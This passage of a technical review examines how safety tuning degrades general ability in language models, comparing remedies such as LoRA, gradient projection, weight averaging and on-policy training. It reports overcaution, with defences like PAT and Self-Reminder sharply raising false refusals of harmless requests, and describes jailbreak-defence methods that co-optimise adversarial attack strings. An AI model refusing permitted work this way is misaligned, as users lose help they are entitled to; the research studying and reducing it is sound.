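Each of the proposed causes has an experiment in its favour and at least one result that it can't explain alone:

| Proposed cause | Best evidence for it | Result it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| The safety answers differ from the model's own writing | Rewriting DirectRefusal raised reasoning from 18.5 to 48.7 | LoRA preserved reasoning with the original answers |
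| The answers teach the model to stop reasoning early | DirectRefusal cost far more than SafeChain | A rewritten refusal with an equally short thought did much less harm |
| Tuning changes too many directions in the weights | Rank-1 LoRA gave safety with little loss | Rewriting helped even when all the weights were free to change |

The explanations are compatible. A one-sentence thought is very unlike a reasoning model's normal output, so short reasoning is one kind of mismatch. Unfamiliar answers also start with a low probability, so the model has to change more to produce them, and full tuning lets the change spread in many directions. Limiting either the mismatch or the number of directions could therefore prevent most of the damage.

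The third explanation has the weakest support. LoRA and full tuning change the weights by different amounts as well as in different numbers of directions, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't hold the amount constant. Their comparison of ranks is more specific, but it relies heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

Counting refusals and measuring the length of thoughts would help show whether a tuned model is refusing problems or has stopped reasoning. Xie and colleagues report that models tuned on the original answers kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they link this to the low similarity of the MATH500 solutions. If refusals alone lowered s1.1-7B's MATH500 score from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent, the model must have refused about 87 per cent of the problems. But it scored 25.8 per cent on GPQA, about the same as guessing. A model that refused most of the GPQA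 questions would normally score lower, so s1.1-7B had probably stopped reasoning on them without refusing.

The later results count strongly against Huang and colleagues' view that the trade-off is built in. Xie and colleagues kept the same two-stage process and trained on target answers, yet avoided most of the loss, as did Xue and Mirzasoleiman. Some loss remains in several of the experiments, but its size depends on choices a developer can change.

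### What could apply to a trained prompt

None of these studies trained a prompt. The finding about target answers is the most likely to apply to prompt tuning, which ordinarily uses the same loss. Training a prompt on DirectRefusal would lower the loss by making the model likely to begin any chain of thought with "I should not answer this question!" Because a prompt affects the model in nearly the same way on every request, the model could begin its reasoning about mathematics problems with that sentence too.

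Rewriting the answers would be an easy precaution, but it might not be enough. The models in the DRO study trained on their own answers and still got worse under ordinary prompt tuning, though the unlikelihood loss may have caused this.

The LoRA results are harder to transfer to prompt tuning. A trained prompt changes no weight matrix, so its effect has no rank in the same sense. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's account, LoRA protects reasoning because the size of a rank-1 update's effect depends on the input, so it can be strong for harmful requests and almost absent for algebra. Trained prompts also have few trainable values, but that is not what protects reasoning in this account. The prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined showed little of this selectivity.

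Long reasoning might partly protect a model from the effects of a tuned prompt. If all attention scores were equal, a 100-vector prompt would receive 20 per cent of the attention after 400 tokens, but only 2 per cent after 4,900. The prompt could therefore disturb the start of the reasoning much more than the later steps. The model also either begins solving the problem or refuses at the start, so a researcher testing such a prompt should first check whether the model still attempts the problems.

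## Remedies when only the prompt is trained

A developer who trains only a prompt can protect ordinary answers by adding harmless requests to the training data. The developer can also use a penalty to keep the prompt's effect close to that of a starting prompt, or remove the part of each update that would undo existing behaviour. Researchers have tested these two methods mostly on models that match images with captions. Another option is to attach the prompt to fewer requests.

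### Image classifiers as a test case

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for every possible class and picks the closest one. If f is the image's vector and wᵢ the vector of the caption for class i, the probability of that class is

p(i) = exp(cos(f, wᵢ)/τ) / [the same expression summed over all classes]

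where τ is a constant. CoOp, the method of *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2022), replaces "a photo of a" with trained vectors and keeps CLIP's weights fixed. Its loss is −log p for the correct class.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) split the classes of eleven image collections in half and trained CoOp on 16 images per class from one half. Compared with CLIP using a handwritten caption, average accuracy rose from about 69 to 83 per cent on the trained classes but fell from 74 to 63 per cent on the others.

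CoOp puts the same learned vectors in front of every class name, but its loss compares only the trained classes. Any change that better separates the captions for those classes lowers the loss, regardless of its effect on captions for other classes. Ordinary prompt tuning on a safety set has the same weakness.

KgCoOp (2023) adds a distance penalty:

L = −log p(correct class) + λ × (average over trained classes of ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²)

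Here wᵢ⁰ is the vector of the handwritten caption and λ is 8. Like DRO's penalty on the hidden state, this penalty applies to something the network computes (the encoded captions) rather than to the prompt's own vectors.

ProGrad (2022) filters the updates instead. It computes a gradient g from the usual loss and a second gradient, h, from a loss that measures how far the predictions have moved from untuned CLIP's. If g·h is zero or positive, training uses g as it is. If g·h is negative, the update would push the predictions away from CLIP's, and training uses

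g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

For example, if g = (3, −1) and h = (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the filtered gradient is (3, 0). The filter removes the part that conflicts with CLIP's predictions and leaves the rest unchanged.

PromptSRC (2023) trains vectors in several layers of both the image and the text network. It penalises changes to the image vectors, the caption vectors and the predictions, averages the prompts from different stages of training, and compares the captions with an average over many handwritten templates. Rounded average accuracies, in per cent, are:

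| Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with handwritten captions | 69 | 74 |
| CoOp | 83 | 63 to 68 |
| ProGrad | 82 | 71 |
| KgCoOp | 81 | 74 |
| PromptSRC | 84 | 76 |

Papers report different figures for CoOp's accuracy on new classes because it depends on the training settings. KgCoOp recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost on new classes but lost about two points on the trained ones. PromptSRC did better than untuned CLIP on both trained and new classes. When the same vectors were trained without PromptSRC's protections, accuracy on new classes was about 72 per cent. Adding only the penalties raised it to about 75 per cent, so they account for most of the benefit.

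The results are good evidence that a penalty computed only on training examples can protect behaviour outside them, but they don't show how far that protection would reach in a chat model. The models tested classify images, so they cannot refuse a request or ramble. Recognising a new class is still the same task with different names, which is a much smaller change than going from answering a question about explosives to writing a poem.

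### Defence prompts with and without harmless requests

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of harmless training data for chat models. Its method, PAT, finds a 15-token prefix that makes a model refuse harmful requests even when a jailbreak string follows them. The prefix is mostly gibberish, but it must consist of ordinary tokens, so PAT has less freedom than methods that train the prompt's vectors directly.

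Training alternates between two searches. One improves a 20-token attack string that pushes the model towards compliance, and the other improves the prefix against the current attack. For the prefix, the loss is

L = α × (loss on answers to harmless requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on refusals of attacked requests)

The data are 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary questions that people typed into Bing. Like the harmless term in Zhao and colleagues' loss, the questions cover only a small sample of what users ask, but they come from real users rather than ChatGPT.

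When Mo and colleagues varied α, the weight on harmless data, on Vicuna, a smaller value improved resistance to attacks but lowered the MMLU score. This supports using harmless data as a remedy, although changing its weight is not the same as leaving it out. A very long prefix also risked lowering the MMLU score.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presents RPO, a method that trains a 20-token suffix on 25 harmful instructions. At intervals, RPO picks whichever of three kinds of jailbreak works best against the current suffix, then adjusts the suffix so that the model refuses again. The loss does not reward good answers to harmless requests.

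Both groups measured the cost on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations scored out of 10. In the table, each cell gives the MT-Bench score without and with the defence:

| Model | PAT | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B for PAT, 13B for RPO) | 6.55 → 6.68 | 6.57 → 5.96 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 6.75 → 6.78 | 6.18 → 6.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.39 → 8.06 | 8.32 → 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 9.32 → 8.77 | 9.32 → 9.20 |

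PAT looks better on three of the four models, but RPO lowered GPT-4's score much less. The undefended Llama 2 scored 6.75 in one study and 6.18 in the other, a gap about as large as the biggest drop in the table, so small differences between the columns mean little. RPO's developers also optimised their suffix on Llama 2 and transferred it to the other models, whereas PAT's developers made a separate prefix for each of the two open models. The comparison gives at most mild support for adding harmless requests.

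Mo and colleagues also report that PAT improved coding and reasoning but lowered scores in science and the humanities. A higher average score therefore doesn't rule out losses in some subjects.

Their tables also include DRO, filling a gap in the original DRO study. DRO did little harm to knowledge, lowering MMLU by 1.0 point on Vicuna and 0.7 on Llama 2. It lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.10 on Vicuna and 0.52 on Llama 2. The developers of a rival method made these measurements, but the larger loss for Llama 2 chat is consistent with its earlier poor results with safety prompts.

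### What an independent test found

Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, tested PAT and six other defences on seven models. To measure accuracy, they took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, asked the model to analyse the options and required the answer in a fixed format. An answer in the wrong format counted as an error. They measured over-refusal on 500 requests that sound harmful, half of them labelled harmless and half controversial, and counted partial refusals as refusals. All figures are percentages, without and with PAT:

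| Model | MMLU, by PAT's developers | Accuracy, independent | False refusals, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 51.2 → 50.9 | 48 → 50 | 11 → 35 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 50.5 → 50.2 | 31 → 2 | 46 → 47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 → 60.8 | 65 → 46 | 8 → 39 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 → 77.3 | 77 → 80 | 9 → 6 |

The claim that PAT maintains a model's usefulness is true for GPT-4 but not for the other models. Vicuna kept its accuracy, but its false refusals tripled, a change that MMLU and MT-Bench are poorly suited to detect. Llama 3, which is not in the table, lost 8 points of accuracy, and its false refusal rate rose from 19 to 58 per cent.

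Forgetting alone can't explain Llama 2 chat's score of 2 per cent, because guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The model must have stopped giving answers in the required form, either because it refused or because it wrote something else. The second is more likely, since its false refusals hardly changed on the other test. PAT's developers would not have seen this failure if they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options, as is common. *InstructReplay* found the same difference between multiple-choice and written answers.

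The prompt's position is another possible explanation for the Llama 2 result. Mai and colleagues describe PAT's prompts as suffixes, but the developers trained them as prefixes. If the test placed the tokens after the request, it used them in a position they were not optimised for. That would be a fair criticism of the test, though Vicuna's accuracy did not fall under the same conditions.

Only Vicuna and Llama 2 chat had prompts made specifically for them. The other five models received a general-purpose prompt published with PAT for transfer, so their losses are weaker evidence of what careful tuning would do. Llama 2 chat, the strongly aligned model, again lost far more accuracy than the weakly aligned Vicuna, while Vicuna lost more of its willingness to answer. Two models are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

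Self-Reminder, a short written prompt that tells the model to act responsibly, caused more false refusals than PAT in five of the seven models. For Llama 2 chat, the false refusal rate was 76 per cent. But Self-Reminder never lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. In this test, the written prompt mainly made models refuse, while PAT's trained prompt could also disrupt their answers.

That pattern doesn't hold on every task. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences, including written prompts but not PAT or RPO. With one of those prompts, Self-Reminder, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 per cent on instruction following, against 75 without it. The same prompt cut its school mathematics score from 81 to 48 per cent, so a developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the damage.

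### Leaving most requests alone

RPO's developers found that models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their answers, mainly when the instruction was short. This fits the attention formula, in which a prompt can have more influence over short requests. The developers suggest adding the suffix only to longer requests, since strong jailbreaks tend to be long.

However, length is a crude filter. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reports an average of 18 tokens for the plainly worded harmful requests in HarmBench, so a length rule would leave them to the model's own safeguards. For WildJailbreak, a set of requests with elaborate framing, it reports averages of 142 tokens for harmful requests and 191 for harmless ones. A length rule would therefore attach the suffix to the harmless requests that a model is most likely to misread.

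Saglam and Kalogerias avoid a shared prompt altogether. They adjust the input vectors of each request separately, and only after the model has produced a harmful answer. The model first answers normally, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the answer stands. Otherwise the method adds random noise to the request's vectors in eight different ways, generates an answer for each and estimates which direction reduces the harm:

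g = average of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

X holds the request's vectors, Uᵢ is one sample of noise, μ sets the noise's size, and Φ is the harm score of the resulting answer. If adding the noise lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4, the bracket is negative, so subtracting g moves X in the direction of that noise. The software rescales g to length 1 before each step and repeats the process up to ten times.

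A distance limit keeps the cosine similarity between the new and original vectors at 0.2 or more. This limit is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 78 degrees, but in practice the vectors changed so little that the nearest word to each one was still the original.

On 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers before the procedure and none afterwards. The count also fell to zero for three other models, with 4 to 20 billion weights. Gemma 3 1B's count fell only from 278 to 59, which Saglam and Kalogerias attribute to weak safety training or the model's shorter vectors. These counts overstate the method's success, because the service that guided the search also scored the results, and it would not flag an incoherent answer.

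They checked for side effects on WildJailbreak's 210 harmless requests and found that the harm scores did not rise. This was certain for answers that already scored below 0.1, because the procedure stops before changing them. That guarantee is a real strength, and no shared safety prompt offers it. But harm scores can't show whether the procedure damaged harmless answers that scored above 0.1, such as a violent scene in a story. The search may have turned some of these into refusals or worse prose, and the harm scores would improve in either case.

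The protection is also slow. Each adjusted request took 8 to 29 seconds on two graphics processors, with answers of only 128 tokens. An operator needs access to the model's input vectors and a moderation service that can judge every answer. Anyone with such a service could also block the flagged answers, so the benefit is that the user gets a safe answer instead of none.

### A comparison a practitioner could run

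None of these studies shows whether general data, a distance penalty or shorter training would have prevented the drop that Zheng and colleagues measured under ordinary prompt tuning. One modest experiment could test all of them on the same safety set, with the loss

L = S + βG + λD

S is the negative log-likelihood of safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to matched harmless ones. It should contain no unlikelihood term, which may have caused damage of its own in the DRO study. G is the same loss on a few thousand everyday instructions, with answers that the model wrote itself without any prompt. D measures how far the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities on the harmless half of the safety set:

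D = average of Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀ is the model without a prompt, p the model with it, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Computing D on the safety set rather than on the everyday instructions keeps the penalty separate from the general data.

Four training runs cover every combination of G and D switched on or off. They should use the same starting prompt, number of steps and number of safety examples per step. Early stopping needs no further runs if the software saves the prompt every ten steps. The stopping rule should use the loss on held-out everyday instructions, because held-out safety requests may not show the damage.

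A prompt saved very early in training will preserve general ability because it has not yet changed the model's behavior. A fair comparison therefore uses prompts with the same rate of compliance with harmful requests. Plotting general ability against compliance for every saved prompt would show this comparison directly, with the untuned model and the written safety prompt as reference points.

Tests of general ability should cover at least everyday instructions, school mathematics and instruction following, all with written answers. The scorer should record answer lengths and count format errors separately from wrong answers. With 1,000 everyday instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 60 per cent is about 1.5 points, compared with 5 points for the 100 used in the DRO study. For over-refusal, XSTest covers requests that sound dangerous, and the everyday instructions show whether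 refusals have spread further. Comparing quality only on requests that the model answered both with and without the prompt separates loss of quality from over-refusal.

Testing Llama 2 chat and Mistral Instruct v0.1 would allow comparison with the earlier results, and testing a recent open model would show whether those results still apply. Using three random seeds for each of the four combinations on each model would require 36 training runs. If only the runs with G preserve general ability at the same level of safety, missing general data was the problem, as Zheng and colleagues suspected. If a prompt saved early in the plain run does equally well, the original training probably went on too long, and the simplest remedy would be to stop it sooner.

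## Remedies when the weights are tuned

A developer who tunes a model's weights can add harmless requests or a penalty, as with a trained prompt. The developer can also remove part of each weight update, average the weights from before and after tuning, or use LoRA to limit what tuning changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compared four remedies on the same two models. Their own method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), gave the best balance between safety and general ability, although their summary score overstates its lead.

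### Removing part of each safety update

OGPSA edits the gradient of the safety loss before each training step. First, it calculates the gradient of the training loss on small batches from two general reference sets of 200 examples each. One set comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, and the other from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones. Call the two gradients g₁ and g₂. The software then turns them into two directions of length 1 that are at right angles to each other:

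u₁ = g₁ / ‖g₁‖

v₂ = g₂ − (g₂·u₁) u₁

u₂ = v₂ / ‖v₂‖

If v₂ is almost zero, g₂ adds no new direction and the software drops it. Otherwise u₁ and u₂ span a plane, the low-rank subspace that stands for general ability. The last step subtracts the part of the safety gradient s that lies in this plane:

s′ = s − (s·u₁) u₁ − (s·u₂) u₂

Training then uses s′ instead of s.

In a model with only two weights and one general direction, (1, 0), a safety gradient of (3, 4) has a component of 3 along the general direction. The software subtracts 3 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 4). Only the second weight changes, and for a very small step the general loss stays the same. The safety loss still falls, but at 16/25 of the rate it would with the full gradient. Sun and colleagues prove that no other step of the same length lowers the safety loss faster while leaving the reference losses unchanged to a first approximation.

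The method removes the shared component even when keeping it would lower the general loss. Suppose the gradient of the general loss points along (1, 0). A step against a safety gradient of (3, 4) would lower both losses, while a step against (−3, 4) would raise the general loss. The projection turns both safety gradients into (0, 4). ProGrad, the filter for trained prompts, removes the component only when the two gradients conflict.

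### What a first-order guarantee leaves uncovered

For a weight change Δ, the general loss changes by

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + smaller terms

where H describes how the loss curves. The projection makes the first term zero but leaves the second. Suppose the general loss is x + ½y² and both weights start at 0. The gradient is (1, 0), so the projected step changes only y. With a step size of 0.1 and the gradient (0, 4), y becomes −0.4 and the general loss rises by 0.08. The gradient at the new point is (1, −0.4), so the old direction is already slightly out of date.

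OGPSA therefore recalculates the directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training. On SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 per cent before safety tuning and 0.8 per cent after ordinary tuning. With projection, the model scored 3.6 per cent when OGPSA recalculated the directions every 30 steps and 1.0 per cent when it never did.

The guarantee also covers only the reference sets. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a direction from UltraFeedback alone raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent, while one from HaluEval raised it to 3.2. The reference set doesn't always have to match the test this closely, since after training on target answers, 200 school mathematics problems were enough to restore the SimpleQA score to 3.4 per cent. Mathematics and trivia questions both call for an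 answer rather than a refusal, so the projection may partly protect the general tendency to answer, but nobody has tested this.

Each reference gradient is an average, so an update can still improve some reference answers while making others worse. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step separately. This can bring back some of the component the projection removed.

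### Four remedies on the same models

The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned. The safety set paired 10,000 requests from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the results on prompt tuning came from much smaller sets of a few hundred examples.

Sun and colleagues trained the models in three ways: on the target answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and with both methods in sequence. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Each cell in the table gives the average of four safety tests, then the average of six general tests, in per cent. The general tests cover factual knowledge, science, instruction following, helpfulness and robustness to altered text.

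| Method | Llama, target answers | Qwen, target answers | Llama, then DPO | Qwen, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 62.7, 49.3 | 55.8, 56.9 | 62.7, 49.3 | 55.8, 56.9 |
| Plain tuning | 79.8, 47.0 | 85.4, 53.7 | 79.7, 43.1 | 88.4, 51.8 |
| Averaged weights | 69.9, 48.7 | 73.6, 55.5 | 72.7, 48.2 | 77.6, 54.5 |
| LoRA | 77.7, 45.6 | 88.1, 52.5 | 80.1, 32.8 | 89.2, 42.9 |
| 10,000 general examples added | 65.2, 46.5 | 68.4, 52.0 | 69.2, 48.0 | 73.7, 54.1 |
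| Projection (OGPSA) | 80.1, 48.7 | 83.1, 55.7 | 80.0, 47.9 | 87.8, 55.0 |

In the two-stage training, projection prevented about 78 per cent of Llama's loss of general ability and 63 per cent of Qwen's, with almost no loss of safety. Averaging and general data protected Llama's general scores equally well, but both removed much of the safety gain.

Adding general data worked surprisingly badly. The UltraFeedback answers were so long that the safety data supplied only about 16 per cent of the training tokens, which probably explains the weaker safety. After training on target answers alone, the models with general data also scored lower on the general tests than those without it. Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 64.3 per cent to 57.3 with safety data alone and to 53.4 with the mixture. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback answers, so training on them may have pulled Qwen away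 from its own way of answering. That would fit the reasoning-model results, where rewriting safety answers in the model's own words prevented much of the damage. A smaller general set with self-written answers might therefore do better, but the study didn't test one.

In the two-stage training, projection raised the paper's headline figure, the "average gain", from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama. This figure is the mean percentage change over all ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score has a large effect on it. For Qwen, 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, where the score was 0.5 per cent after plain tuning and 3.0 per cent with projection. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement. The plain averages in the table are still higher with projection, but by a smaller margin.

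Sun and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal either. They used only the harmful half of XSTest, and all four safety tests reward refusals. The training answers were all refusals, so it would have been natural to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The paper also reports no error bars, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

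Weight averaging is an older remedy. Lin, Lin and colleagues tested it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model that they first tuned on conversations and then trained to give answers people prefer. As the preference score rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call the alignment tax. It is broader than the safety tax because the training data covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

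If θ₀ stands for the weights before this training and θ for those after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

With α = 0.2, a weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.52. The developer can choose α after training and try several values with little compute.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights or the outputs. All of them reduced the alignment tax but somewhat lowered preference scores, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every setting. It also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed data was up to four times the size of the preference data. The researchers note that even a sample of that size is only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

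Their explanation is that the two sets of weights rely on partly different features of the text, so a model that combines them is less likely to fail when one feature is misleading. Combining them should help most in the lower layers, where different tasks need similar features. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 of the 26 did improve both the preference score and performance on the other tasks. The researchers therefore gave the lower, middle and upper parts of the network separate values of α. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent. The second gain is small enough to be noise, and the researchers acknowledge that the tax didn't disappear.

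Those tests measured preference, and averaging seems to weaken refusals more. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, averaging recovered between 53 and 82 per cent of the lost general score but gave up between 33 and 58 per cent of the safety gain. The share recovered was larger than the share given up in all four columns of the table, but a developer who needs most of the added safety would still find the loss large.

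### Does LoRA forget less?

The usual source for this claim is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question–answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of text. They measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

After training on programming questions, the model scored 41.4 per cent on these tests with full fine-tuning and 50.9 per cent with LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA at that rank also learned less, solving 41.7 per cent of HumanEval's programming tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent for full fine-tuning. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. After training on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 scored only slightly higher than full fine-tuning on the forgetting tests (56.7 per cent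 against 55.9), and full fine-tuning gave the better overall trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that developers can use rank to choose between learning more and forgetting less.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which is evidence against the idea that part of its protection comes from learning less. In one case, with large learning rates, LoRA forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still loses a good deal of earlier ability and that penalizing changes to important weights saves roughly 4 points.

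The safety comparison supports this less favourable view of LoRA, which lowered general scores more than full tuning in five of the six combinations of model and training. In Llama's two-stage training, LoRA cut instruction following from 67.3 to 16.8 per cent, while full tuning cut it to 43.3. The learning rate may be the reason, since Sun and colleagues used 0.0001 for LoRA and apparently a hundredth of that for full tuning. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but perhaps not a hundred times higher. Rank-1 LoRA kept reasoning models both safe and capable, so the method can work well for safety, but it doesn't always.

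### Training on what the model already writes

Reinforcement learning is an on-policy method, meaning that the model learns from its own current answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why it seems to do less damage than training on fixed target answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's other abilities.

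The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved:

D = average over new-task requests of Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

This has the same form as the penalty D proposed for trained prompts, but here p₀ is the original model, p is the tuned model and y is a whole answer. A curve based on D accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 per cent in the language models.

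The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for odd digits. It can reach 99 per cent accuracy by scaling up both even answers in proportion, to 0.7425 and 0.2475, or by putting 0.98 on "8" and 0.01 on "4". D is about 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second, although the accuracy is the same.

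Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives. Training on fixed target answers can lead the model to the second. A variant of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers also stayed close to the original model, so the effect doesn't depend on penalties for wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels with the smallest possible D and trained the classifier on them. It forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. Training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that a developer could keep the simpler method of training on target answers but choose the targets more carefully.

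None of these experiments involved safety. The distance also can't be very small when the task is to turn compliance into refusal. If a model complies with a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, even the closest safe version has to answer that request very differently. Careful targets can only avoid changes the task doesn't need.

### The learning rate may matter more

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and training on target answers change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated one of these, the source of the answers. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to match the next-token probabilities of larger ones on scientific, medical and arithmetic questions. The small model wrote the answers used for this matching in some runs, and the large model wrote them in others.

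In the main Llama experiments, it made little difference who wrote them. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With one of the two training losses, the models did almost as well on the new task at the lower rate, so the forgetting was avoidable.

This weakens the case for on-policy training but doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best results across many settings rather than results at a single learning rate. The large model also supplied a full set of probabilities at every token, which carries much more information than the single written answer available in ordinary training on a safety set. Still, anyone who sees damage after tuning should try a lower learning rate before building a more elaborate method.

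Other work questions whether one distance can explain forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted equally far from their starting point by another measure of distance, but one retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 95 per cent. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty on new-task requests protects old abilities only if those requests are similar enough to old-task ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds forgetting by the distance measured on requests from earlier tasks. Harmful requests have little in common with algebra, so a small D on the safety set is only weak evidence that the model can still do algebra. However, DRO's penalty used only safety questions and still protected everyday answers.

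*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage to tokens where the model assigns high probability to one continuation and the target answer has another. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting in its tests. But safety training needs some of these tokens. If a model strongly predicts that its answer will begin with "Sure" and the target begins with "Sorry", training has to change that prediction. The method might work better on later tokens, where the conflict is often about wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified classifier that fitting the style of new answers can disturb earlier predictions even when those answers are entirely correct.

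### Turning a written policy into trained behaviour

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy training to safety without written target answers. The developer starts with a safety policy in plain language. For the general experiments, this was an adapted risk profile from NIST, the US standards institute. A strong language model then writes harmful requests that would violate the policy.

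Two copies of the model take part in training. The teacher sees the policy before each request and the student doesn't. For each request the student writes an answer, y₁ … y_L, and the loss compares the two copies' next-token probabilities at every position:

L = sum over positions t of Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

The inner sum runs over possible next tokens v, where p_S is the student's probability for v and p_T is the teacher's. If the student begins with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 10 per cent, and the policy reverses these figures for the teacher, the first position contributes 1.76. At positions where the policy makes no difference, the contribution is zero and the model learns nothing. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training.

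A filter first picks the requests on which the policy matters most. For each request, it takes the average log-probability that the student gives its own answer and subtracts the average that the student gives the teacher's answer. It keeps the requests with the largest differences. With the same amount of training, Qwen2.5-7B's resistance to one set of jailbreaks was 88 per cent with the filter and 74 per cent with a random selection.

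The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The general score averages tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. NSPO is a reinforcement-learning method that, like OGPSA, restricts updates to protect general ability.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Written policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
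| Training on target answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| NSPO | 8.2 | 84.8 | 43.6 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

PolicyAlign had the lowest attack rate and kept general ability intact. It did the same in three other models with 3 to 14 billion weights, including the more recent Qwen3-4B. It caused less over-refusal than the other training methods, but the share of harmless XSTest requests answered still fell by 2 to 7 points in the four models. The written policy alone left general scores almost unchanged but caused more refusals than PolicyAlign, much as written safety prompts did elsewhere.

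The comparison with target answers doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from the model's own output, because the target answers came from the strong model that wrote the requests and the loss was also different. A useful baseline would be to train the student on fixed answers that the teacher had written under the policy. This would show whether the model's own wording is enough or whether the student has to write fresh answers throughout training.

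*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) identifies another risk of this kind of training. If the teacher's answers differ from the original model's in ways the task doesn't require, copying them should cause extra forgetting, assuming that forgetting grows with the distance between the two distributions of answers. A long policy might make the teacher wordier or more cautious in general, and the student could pick up both habits. Wu and colleagues' general tests might not reveal this because they didn't include everyday instructions. Wu and colleagues also note that they tested only single text requests and that real policies may be long, vague or contradictory.

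### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Data beyond the safety set | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None | Possibly more steps | Training settings |
| General data | 10,000 examples in the comparison | 2.2 times plain tuning | Training data |
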